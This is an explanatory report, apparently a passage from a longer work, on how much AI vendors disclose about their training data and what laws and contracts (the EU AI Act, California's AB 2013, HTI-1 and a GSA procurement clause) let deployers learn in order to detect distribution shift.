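For a large language model, a random sample of either kind may be less useful than it sounds. Suppose one training document in a million is a customer's letter to an insurer. A dataset of ten billion documents would contain 10,000 such letters, but a random sample of 10,000 would have only a 1% chance of containing one. The insurer would learn only that its letters differ from the average web page, which it already knew. It would learn more if the vendor searched the full dataset for the texts closest to the insurer's own letters.

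Summary statistics cover the full dataset and take up little space. If each embedding has 768 numbers, the average and the covariance matrix together have about 296,000 distinct entries, which fit in a file of about a megabyte. But a single average is a poor summary of text that ranges from poetry to computer code, so the vendor could instead publish the averages of 1,000 clusters and the share of documents in each. The deployer would also need the exact version of the encoder that produced the statistics.

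These statistics would show whether the model was trained on similar text, but not whether the deployer's task covers such text, so the insurer would still need its own baseline to catch letters about pets.

A detector ranks lower because the deployer sees only its scores and can learn what it misses only by sending it inputs known to be odd. It might still be the most accurate option, since the vendor can build it using the model's internal layers and all the training data.

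Known gaps rank last because a list of them includes only those somebody thought to write down. But a known gap can be enough to show that an individual input is unfamiliar. For example, if the vendor removed all Polish text, a simple language identifier will catch a letter in Polish.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Vendors disclose very little about their training data. The best evidence is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their flagship models. (A foundation model is a large, general model that developers adapt or build products on.) The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model and its release; and 36 cover its use and effects.

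Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond to their scores.

The 13 companies in the index scored an average of 40.7 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each. Companies did especially badly on the five indicators about the properties of their training data, where the average was 15% and eight companies scored zero.

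The total score can mislead a deployer. AI21 Labs came third overall but was one of the eight companies with no points for data properties. EleutherAI, a research group, objected that the first edition of the index really measures how well a company documents a commercial product. This objection matters less to a deployer, which is buying a commercial product, than to a researcher, but a deployer should still look at individual indicators instead of the total.

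| What the company disclosed | Companies, of 13 |
|---|---|
| Size of the training data | 5 |
| Shares of languages | 1 or 2 |
| Shares of subject areas or types of source | 1 or 2 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |
| How it numbers and retires versions | 7 |
| A change log | 13 |
| Quantisation of the served model | 7 |

Some of these counts are inferred from other results. IBM met all five indicators on data properties. Writer met two, including size, and no other company met any except size. So at most two companies disclosed the share of each language in their training data, and at most two disclosed its subject areas. The figure for quantisation is the companies' total points for release minus their points for the other release indicators.

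Overlap between training data and test questions matters because a vendor's published accuracy is often the only baseline a new deployer has. Suppose a model has trained on 20% of a benchmark's questions and answers all of those correctly, but only 80% of the others. The vendor will report 84% accuracy, while a deployer with equally difficult new questions should expect 80%. If the deployer then measures 80%, it may wrongly conclude that its inputs have shifted.

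All 13 companies publish a change log, but the logs may be incomplete. Wan and colleagues gave a point for having a log and did not check whether it listed every change. The deployer still needs a probe set to detect changes that a vendor leaves out.

The index also has no indicator for collection dates, held-out samples, embedding statistics or detectors shipped with the model. Its designers were interested in public accountability, including how companies pay data workers, so a vendor could score 100 and still disclose little that helps a deployer detect distribution shift.

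#### Comparing 2025 with 2024

The sharp drop from the 2024 average score of 58 may partly reflect changes to the indicators rather than less disclosure. For 2025, Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators, adapted 36 from old ones and kept only 9 unchanged. They made several stricter on purpose.

The set of companies in the index also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new and averaged only 21.5. Scores for the nine companies rated in both years fell by five or six points on average, about a third of the 17-point drop in the overall average.

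Some of that smaller drop may be due to who wrote the reports. Companies that prepared their own scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers wrote, partly because they could disclose information that had not been public. In 2025, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to prepare a report, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the research centre behind the project.

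Some vendors also disclosed less than before. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported training its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but it gave no figure for its 2025 model. Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18, and it lost all its points for upstream resources, the category that includes training data.

### What OpenAI and IBM disclosed

Vendors usually describe their training data in a model card or system card published with the model. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes the 2025 card for OpenAI's o3, which describes "diverse datasets, including information that is publicly available on the internet". The card also lists data from partners and material from users, human trainers and researchers. The report's scorers gave no point for this description because it doesn't make clear how OpenAI acquired the data. The report's entries for data size, languages and subject areas all read "Not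 disclosed".

This description fits almost any large language model, so the insurer can't use it to tell whether its letters resemble the training data. OpenAI also wrote that it filters the data to reduce personal information, which might be of some use. Customers' letters are full of names, addresses and policy numbers, so they may differ from the filtered text in that respect. But OpenAI doesn't say in the card how much the filters remove.

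Vendors are more open about training cutoffs, but a single cutoff date is much less useful than collection dates for each source, because much of the text may be years older than the cutoff.

IBM's answers are far more specific. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, the company names its largest public datasets, which include FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline, and its suppliers of licensed data. It gives the size of the training data for its Granite models as 12 trillion tokens. It also estimates the shares of languages and subjects:

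| Language | Share of documents, excluding code | Subject | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | Finance and business | 40% |
| French | 2.3% | News and politics | 10% |
| Spanish | 2.1% | Lifestyle | 9% |
| German | 2.0% | Education and science | 7% |
| Arabic | 0.19% | Computer code | 7% |
| Unknown | 6.9% | Health | 6% |

The table leaves out some smaller categories. If 10% of the insurer's letters were in German, the insurer could see that German is five times as common in its letters as in IBM's data. That doesn't mean the model has seen little German, because 2% of 12 trillion tokens is 240 billion. Even the Arabic share would come to more than 20 billion tokens if Arabic documents are of average length.

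IBM's percentages also don't describe the training distribution exactly. The company calculated them before it sampled the documents to make the final mixture. If it then used finance documents at half the rate of everything else, their share would fall from 40% to 25%. Finance and business text makes up a large share, but the insurer can't tell how much of it is about insurance, let alone how much consists of letters from customers.

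#### Using the published filters

IBM's description of its filters may be more useful to a monitor than the percentages. The company kept text in twelve languages, so the insurer could flag any letter written in a different language. Some text in other languages probably got through the filters, perhaps as part of the "unknown" 6.9%, but Polish or Welsh would be rare.

IBM also removed low-quality documents, such as those with bullet points on more than 90% of lines or more than one symbol for every ten words. The insurer could apply the same rules to its own letters. Its new web form, which puts a line of codes above each letter, might push some short letters over the symbol limit, depending on which symbols IBM counts. Another filter removed hateful, abusive or profane text, so the training data may resemble very angry complaints less than polite ones.

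A letter that fails these tests may not be new to the model, because IBM also used licensed and synthetic data, which it may have filtered differently. Still, the deployer can use the rules as checks that come from the training process and take almost no compute to run.

IBM does not distribute its training set, because of licensing restrictions, but it has published the recipe it used to filter its web data. A deployer can apply the recipe to the same public web crawl to build a reference sample, then compare the sample with live inputs. The sample would not cover the licensed or synthetic data, or reproduce the final mixture.

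IBM has continued in this way. DataNorth's *IBM releases Granite 4.2* describes a 2026 model that comes with "an unusually detailed training disclosure".

Developers who publicly release a model's weights usually disclose much less about its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. It also mentions an exception, a Swiss public consortium that released the data and training code for its national model along with the weights.

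Governments have begun to require summaries of training data, but Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that the practices, standards and rationales behind AI systems remain hidden. IBM's filters support this argument, since a list of IBM's sources would not have shown which languages the company removed.

### Why vendors withhold this information

Companies most often cite trade secrets as their reason for withholding information. Anthropic's entry in the index stated for 27 of the 100 indicators that the information was proprietary and was withheld "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google withheld information on 30 indicators and gave more specific reasons for some. For training data, it cited the risk of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful text where a vendor is likely to collect it.

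Wan and colleagues point out that continuing copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from disclosing what they trained on. Anthropic settled one copyright case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion. Privacy concerns make it harder to publish a sample of the data, because web text can contain personal information even after filtering.

These are all serious reasons not to publish the training data or a large sample of it. They are weaker reasons to withhold summary statistics and detectors, which a vendor can design to reveal much less.

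#### Trade secrets

A competitor could use published statistics about a vendor's training data to estimate its secret mixture of sources. Suppose an embedding is a single number, and that news articles average 2 and computer code averages 10. If a vendor trained only on these and published an overall average of 4, a competitor could work out that 25% of the data was code. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so a competitor that knew the average for each type of text could estimate many shares at once. Google makes a similar point about computing power, arguing that separate figures could together reveal its approach.

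The vendor could reveal less by publishing statistics only for the kinds of text that matter to a particular customer. A detector would reveal even less. A competitor could send it thousands of documents to see which ones resemble the training data, but would learn little about how common each type was, and the vendor could limit the number of requests.

IBM shows that a company can disclose its training data mixture and stay in business. In IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, Heiko Ludwig, who manages the data platforms for Granite, describes the company's pitch to customers as "Here is how the sausage is made." But IBM may have less to lose than the leading laboratories. DataNorth reports that Granite 4.2 mostly trails Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on published coding tests, so competitors have less reason to copy its mixture.

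#### Copyright and privacy

An average over ten billion documents would not help an author show in a lawsuit that a vendor copied a particular book, because removing one document would change the average by less than a billionth. For the same reason, it would not reveal one person's private details. Averages over small clusters are riskier, since a cluster of ten documents might contain only one person's letters. A vendor should therefore publish a cluster's average only if the cluster contains, say, at least 1,000 documents from many sources.

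The risk from a detector depends on how it works. One that measures the distance to the nearest training document would return 0 for an exact copy of a book in the training data, which would give the book's author the evidence they need. A detector that stores only averages wouldn't provide that evidence. Neither would one that reports three broad bands, such as familiar, borderline and unfamiliar, because many books outside the training data would also count as familiar.

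#### Data poisoning

An attacker who wants to plant text in training data benefits most from knowing which websites a vendor collects and how its filters work. IBM's disclosure carries this risk, but the same details help the deployer. Language shares and averages would help an attacker much less. If a detector is shipped, someone could rewrite a malicious input until it scored as familiar, so the deployer should not rely on the detector for security.

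#### Other possible reasons

Vendors may have unstated reasons for withholding information. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies report less about risks than about capabilities because reporting risks could expose them to lawsuits. Vendors might have the same worry about providing a detector. If it flagged 30% of a hospital's patients as unlike the training data, the vendor would have produced evidence that its product was being used outside the conditions it was trained for.

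Vendors may also disclose little because customers have not asked. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points for upstream resources as the rest, and Wan and colleagues think this is because business customers need such information more than consumers do. Scores on these indicators ranged from 0 to the full 34, which suggests that companies have a good deal of choice in how much they disclose.

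A vendor that won't release statistics or a detector could run the comparison itself. The insurer would send 1,000 letters from January, and the vendor would report what share lay further from the training data than 99% of a held-out sample did. If the vendor reported 4%, the insurer would know that unusual letters were about four times as common in its post as in the training distribution. A competitor would learn almost nothing from that number. The insurer would have to trust the vendor's calculation unless an outside auditor checked it. IBM has given one auditing firm, Schellman, direct access to its training data for a certification.

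## What laws and contracts require vendors to tell deployers

Some laws and contracts now require vendors to disclose some of the information they don't volunteer. None of the rules in the table requires a vendor to hand over a sample of its training data, embedding statistics or a detector, so a deployer has to try to detect distribution shift with less.

| Rule | Who must tell whom what | Status in December 2026 | Use for detecting shift |
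|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Model developers must publish a summary of their training content | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Small |
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(b) | Model developers must give documentation to companies that build on the model | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Moderate, if the documentation is specific |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Sellers of high-risk systems must give buyers instructions for use | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Potentially large |
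| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI must publish a description of their training data | In force since January 2026 | Small |
| US health IT rule, HTI-1 | Makers of certified health record software must describe their predictive tools to users | Applied from January 2025; the government proposed removal in December 2025 | Moderate |
| US bank guidance on model risk | Vendors owe nothing; banks should understand the models they buy | Issued in 2026, not binding | Indirect |
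| US federal procurement clause | Contractors must tell agencies about harmful model changes | In effect since 19 October 2026 | Large for model changes, none for mismatch |

The EU's AI Act treats a company as the "provider" of an AI system if it builds the system and puts it into service under its own name, even for its own use. The insurer would probably be the provider of its letter sorter, although another company trained the model inside it. A hospital that buys a finished sepsis alert system is a deployer under the Act. The insurer can therefore demand documentation under Article 53(1)(b), while the hospital will have to wait until Article 13 takes effect.

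### The EU's public summaries of training content

Article 53(1)(d) requires developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. They must use a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template* explains that the summary must appear on the developer's website and wherever the developer distributes the model, no later than the model's launch in the EU. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

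The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline". *EU AI Act*, Kieran Maynard's dataset of the published summaries, lists their contents as a size band for each type of data, the date of the latest data, and a yes or no for each kind of source.

The size bands are very wide. For text, the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold range. The yes-or-no answers aren't much better for measuring mismatch, because they are the same for a model trained on 99% web pages and 1% licensed books as for one trained on the reverse.

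The template also asks for the date of the latest training data, which the insurer can use to pick out letters that depend on newer laws. Another entry lists the websites from which the developer scraped the most content, normally the top 10% of domains. The insurer could use pages from these sites as a crude reference sample, with the same gaps as one built from IBM's filtering recipe.

#### What developers have published

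Another limitation is that a single summary can cover later versions of a model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers its flagship model, applies its disclosures about types and quantities of data to the model "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". If OpenAI retrained Astra on new data next spring and the answers to the insurer's probe letters changed, the summary might stay the same. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) contains nearly identical wording.

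The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin lists 80 of the summaries in its *GPAI Training Transparency* and has graded 64 of them for transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra's summary got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Twenty-seven of the 64 scored D+ or lower for usefulness, including every graded summary from OpenAI and Anthropic. The seven that scored A+ came from Pleias, Bria AI, OpenLLM France and the Swiss AI Initiative. The lab is mainly concerned with whether people can enforce their rights, so a summary with a high usefulness grade may not be useful for monitoring. One of the A+ summaries describes Apertus, the Swiss public model. Its developers also released the training data, so a deployer can sample the data instead of relying on the summary.

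The lab also has a preliminary list of 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it could find none. Four are IBM models, including Granite 4.2, even though IBM has the highest score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index and its voluntary disclosures contain more than most of the mandatory summaries do. A deployer who judged vendors only by compliance with Article 53(1)(d) would rank IBM below companies that disclose much less.

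Enforcement seems to have made a difference. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that OpenAI published only a very brief description of the training data when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, days after the duty began, and that Google did the same for Gemini 3 that November. In March 2026, the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* described "the few public summaries" available, many of them from open-source developers. OpenAI dated its GPT-5.5 summary 29 July 2026, four days before fines became possible. In August the lab had assessed 39 summaries, and it has since found 80, though new models account for some of that growth.

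The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that none of the training-data summaries it assessed mentioned any of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. If a summary doesn't list a source, a deployer therefore can't assume the model wasn't trained on it.

### Documentation for companies that build on a model

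Article 53(1)(b) is less well known than the public summary but more relevant to the insurer. It requires the model's developer to keep documentation up to date and give it to companies that plan to build the model into their own systems. Annex XII sets the minimum content. Most of it concerns integration, such as the format and maximum length of inputs, but it also includes information on the training, testing and validation data, including their type, origin and curation methods.

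Curation methods could be the most valuable item on that list, because the insurer could turn the vendor's filters into checks on its own letters, as it could with IBM's filters. The documentation doesn't have to be public, so the vendor can be more specific there than in the summary.

Annex XII of the EU AI Act doesn't define how detailed the information has to be, and the Act lets developers protect trade secrets. A vendor might just repeat the sentence about "publicly available" data from its model card. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from providing this information unless the Act classes the model as posing systemic risk, so a deployer of open weights may have no right to the documentation.

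### Instructions and monitoring for high-risk systems

Article 13 of the EU AI Act comes closest to giving deployers the information they need to monitor for distribution shift. It applies to high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The vendor must provide instructions that state the accuracy it measured in testing, the circumstances that could affect it and, where appropriate, specifications for the input data or other relevant information about the training data.

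A deployer can use an input specification in place of the training data for some checks. Suppose the instructions for a sepsis model limit it to adults with at least two sets of blood tests in the past day. A hospital can check every patient against that rule without a reference sample. If 15% of this month's patients fall outside it, the hospital knows the vendor has offered no evidence that the model works for those patients. The hospital still won't know whether the model does badly on them. It could also miss patients who meet the specification but are unlike anyone in the training data.

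Article 26 requires a deployer of a high-risk system to monitor it based on the provider's instructions and to inform the provider of problems where relevant. A deployer that controls the input data must also make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. Because the standard is the intended purpose rather than the training distribution, the Act doesn't require a deployer to measure a mismatch with data it has never seen. However, the quality of its monitoring will depend heavily on the quality of the instructions.

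Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed them until 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* says the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Systems already on the market by the new dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private hospital that keeps using an older sepsis model may therefore never receive the instructions.

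The insurer's letter sorter is probably not high-risk, because the Act's entry on insurance covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. If the insurer did build a high-risk system, Article 25(4) would require it to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information, technical access and help it needs to comply. The Digital Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines, which should make vendors take such agreements more seriously.

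### California, hospitals and banks

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a description of their training data on their websites, similar to the EU summary. The description must include the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, any cleaning of the data, and the period in which the developer collected them. A collection period for each dataset would be more useful than a single cutoff date, but the law requires only a "high-level summary", so a developer can be vague.

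One advantage of AB 2013 for a deployer is that the developer must update the description before releasing a substantial modification. The law defines this to include retraining or fine-tuning that materially changes performance. A change in the description could explain why the insurer's probe answers had changed.

xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. The company argued that the disclosures would give away trade secrets and force it to speak against its will. A federal judge declined in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case went on. If courts eventually accept the trade secret argument, more detailed mandates, such as one that required the exact shares of each kind of text, would be harder to defend than this one.

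HTI-1, a rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services, is far better suited to monitoring. It covers predictive tools that makers of certified health record software, such as Epic and its competitors, supply with their products. These makers must let users see 31 "source attributes" of each tool. The attributes include the criteria for selecting patients for the training data, how relevant those data are to the tool's intended setting, and how the developer monitors accuracy over time. Developers can mark some attributes as unavailable, including accuracy on local data.

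The rule came too late for the hospitals that adopted Epic's first sepsis model. With the attributes, they might have asked earlier about the three health systems behind its training data and about Epic's use of billing codes to identify sepsis. But they could not have used the attributes to calculate that the model's AUROC at Michigan would be 0.63. In December 2025 the department proposed removing the requirement as part of a wider effort to cut regulation of health software. A hospital that wants these attributes for the life of a product should therefore require them in its contract.

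Banks have to get information from vendors without the help of a disclosure law. US bank regulators told banks in SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on the risks of relying on models, to find out what data a vendor had used and to assess how well those data represented the bank's own situation, which is in effect a check for mismatch. In 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with guidance that still holds banks responsible for models they buy but excludes generative AI, so it is more useful for a credit score than for a hosted language model. Neither document binds vendors, but a bank can tell a vendor that bank supervisors will ask about the data.

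### The US federal procurement clause

The rules so far mostly concern what went into a model. The clearest duties to report what happens afterwards are in a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation" from its procurement regulation, so it could take effect without formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts.

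GSA's AI contract clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. An agency therefore keeps its rights under the clause even if the vendor's standard terms let it change the model at any time.

#### Notice of changes

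A contractor has seven calendar days after identifying a material change to report it, if the change makes outputs less truthful, more biased or otherwise worse, or weakens the model's safeguards. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, adds that the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects found. If a contractor updates a model on 1 March and discovers on 20 March that answers have got worse, the agency may not hear until 27 March. An agency running a daily probe set could have detected the decline on 2 March.

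An update can also improve the vendor's benchmarks but make the model worse at the agency's task. In that case, the contractor may not have identified any harmful change to report. Notice is most useful for explaining an alarm, since the agency can use it to confirm that the vendor changed something and see what changed.

The clause also requires contractors to provide summaries of the model routing decisions that their systems record when working as agents. If a system sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one, the agency could use the summaries to check whether the share going to each has changed. This could help it avoid mistaking a new routing rule for a shift in its own documents.

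#### Access to the old and new models together

Before replacing a model, the contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to offer the successor alongside the old one for at least 30 days if it is a major version, or 15 days if it is a minor one. The law firm PilieroMazza called this version of the duty, which was already in the June draft, "far less burdensome" than an earlier one. Because the duty only requires reasonable efforts, an agency can't count on getting the full 30 or 15 days.

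A month with both models is valuable because they can answer the same live inputs, which rules out a change in the inputs as the cause of any difference. Suppose the insurer had such a term and sent 30,000 letters to both models, which disagreed on 600. Clerks need to check only those 600, because wherever the models agree they are both right or both wrong. At two minutes a letter, this takes 20 hours. If the new model is right on 330 of them, the old one on 240 and neither on 30, the new model is more accurate by

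(330 − 240) / 30,000 = 0.3 percentage points

If the models were equally good, a gap of 90 letters would be very unlikely. To detect the same difference reliably from two separate random samples, clerks would have to check about 67,000 letters per model, assuming an accuracy of around 96%. The comparison shows only which model is better, so the insurer still needs a random sample to find out how often both are wrong.

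#### Tests by the buyer

An agency may also run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools. According to Will, the government can assess bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses, and can suspend use of the model at any time. Zava advises buyers to try running such tests during a pilot, because a separate demonstration endpoint may not behave like the live service.

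The insurer's probe set is a test of this kind, and the insurer can run it without the vendor's permission as long as it can send requests to the model. The right to test matters more for finished products. For example, a hospital whose sepsis model runs inside its record system may have no way to feed in 200 old cases and see whether the alerts have changed.

#### Limits of the clause

Many agencies buy through a contractor that doesn't control the model. If the model's developer decides to retire it, the contractor has to tell the agency within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it can. The contractor can't give the agency 30 days with both models if the developer allows only ten.

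The duties extend to subcontractors only if they handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this approach, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The approach is sensible for protecting confidential files but poor for detecting shift, because the model's developer knows the most about the training data. If a contractor runs downloaded weights on its own servers, the developer may never handle government data and so would have none of these duties.

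Another provision could hurt monitoring by requiring the contractor to delete government data, including embeddings and indexes, at the end of a contract unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. An agency that let its contractor store the baseline would lose it during the move to a new vendor, when it most needs to know whether its documents have changed. The agency should export the original documents first, because the old embeddings will be incompatible with the new vendor's.

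### What buyers receive after purchase

Few private buyers have rights like these, and practitioners at the US government's workshops complained that they knew too little about the systems they were supposed to monitor. Hospitals are asking similar questions. In *'AI is a living organism'* (October 2026), Dyrda asked the chief medical information officers of Endeavor Health and Johns Hopkins Medicine Community Physicians about vendors' accountability after launch.

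Customers of a hosted model do reliably get notice of its retirement. Zava cites a message that Anthropic sent to developers on 30 September 2026, announcing that it would retire a dated version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November and recommending a successor. That gave developers 61 days, about twice the federal window, but an insurer could not tell from the notice whether the successor would sort its letters as well as the old one. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation service to shut down on 30 November too. A deployer that kept its test cases there had to move them while testing replacement models, which is a good argument for keeping a probe set on one's own computers.

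### Disclosure by law or by contract

EU lawmakers intended the public summaries of training content mainly for people other than deployers. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) gives the summaries' aims as transparency and helping people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. A list of scraped websites can help a novelist find out whether a particular book was in the training data, but it helps the insurer much less, because the insurer wants to know how common letters like its own were. A single summary for all later versions of a model is also tolerable for the novelist, because the developer can't undo having copied the book, but it does little to help a deployer find out what changed between versions.

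This is a good objection to the current template but a weaker one to mandatory disclosure. The AI Accountability Lab notes that the AI Office intends to revise the template over time. The Office could require the share of each language and subject, collection dates for each major source, the main filters, and a new summary for each release that changes the data. IBM already publishes several of these. Vendors would object that exact shares are trade secrets, but the AI Office could accept ranges instead. Even "between 1% and 5% of documents concern insurance" would be more useful to the insurer than a size band that spans four orders of magnitude.

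A contract can go further than a public summary because the vendor discloses the information to one customer, in confidence. For example, it could require the vendor to compare the insurer's letters with held-out training data every quarter. But a small customer usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms. Zava recommends the federal clause as a model for private contracts "without assuming GSA's bargaining power". A contract with a reseller is weaker still because the reseller lacks some of the vendor's information.

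The federal terms on notice, parallel access and testing are more useful for detecting shift than any training summary a leading vendor has published so far. They are also easier for vendors to accept, because vendors can meet them without revealing anything about the training data. Legislators could extend these terms to customers who can't negotiate, and the EU has taken a step in that direction by requiring written agreements between suppliers and builders of high-risk systems. In the meantime, an insurer that builds on a general-purpose model in the EU can request the Annex XII documentation it is already entitled to. At its next contract renewal, it can also ask for a month of access to both the old and new models whenever the vendor replaces one.
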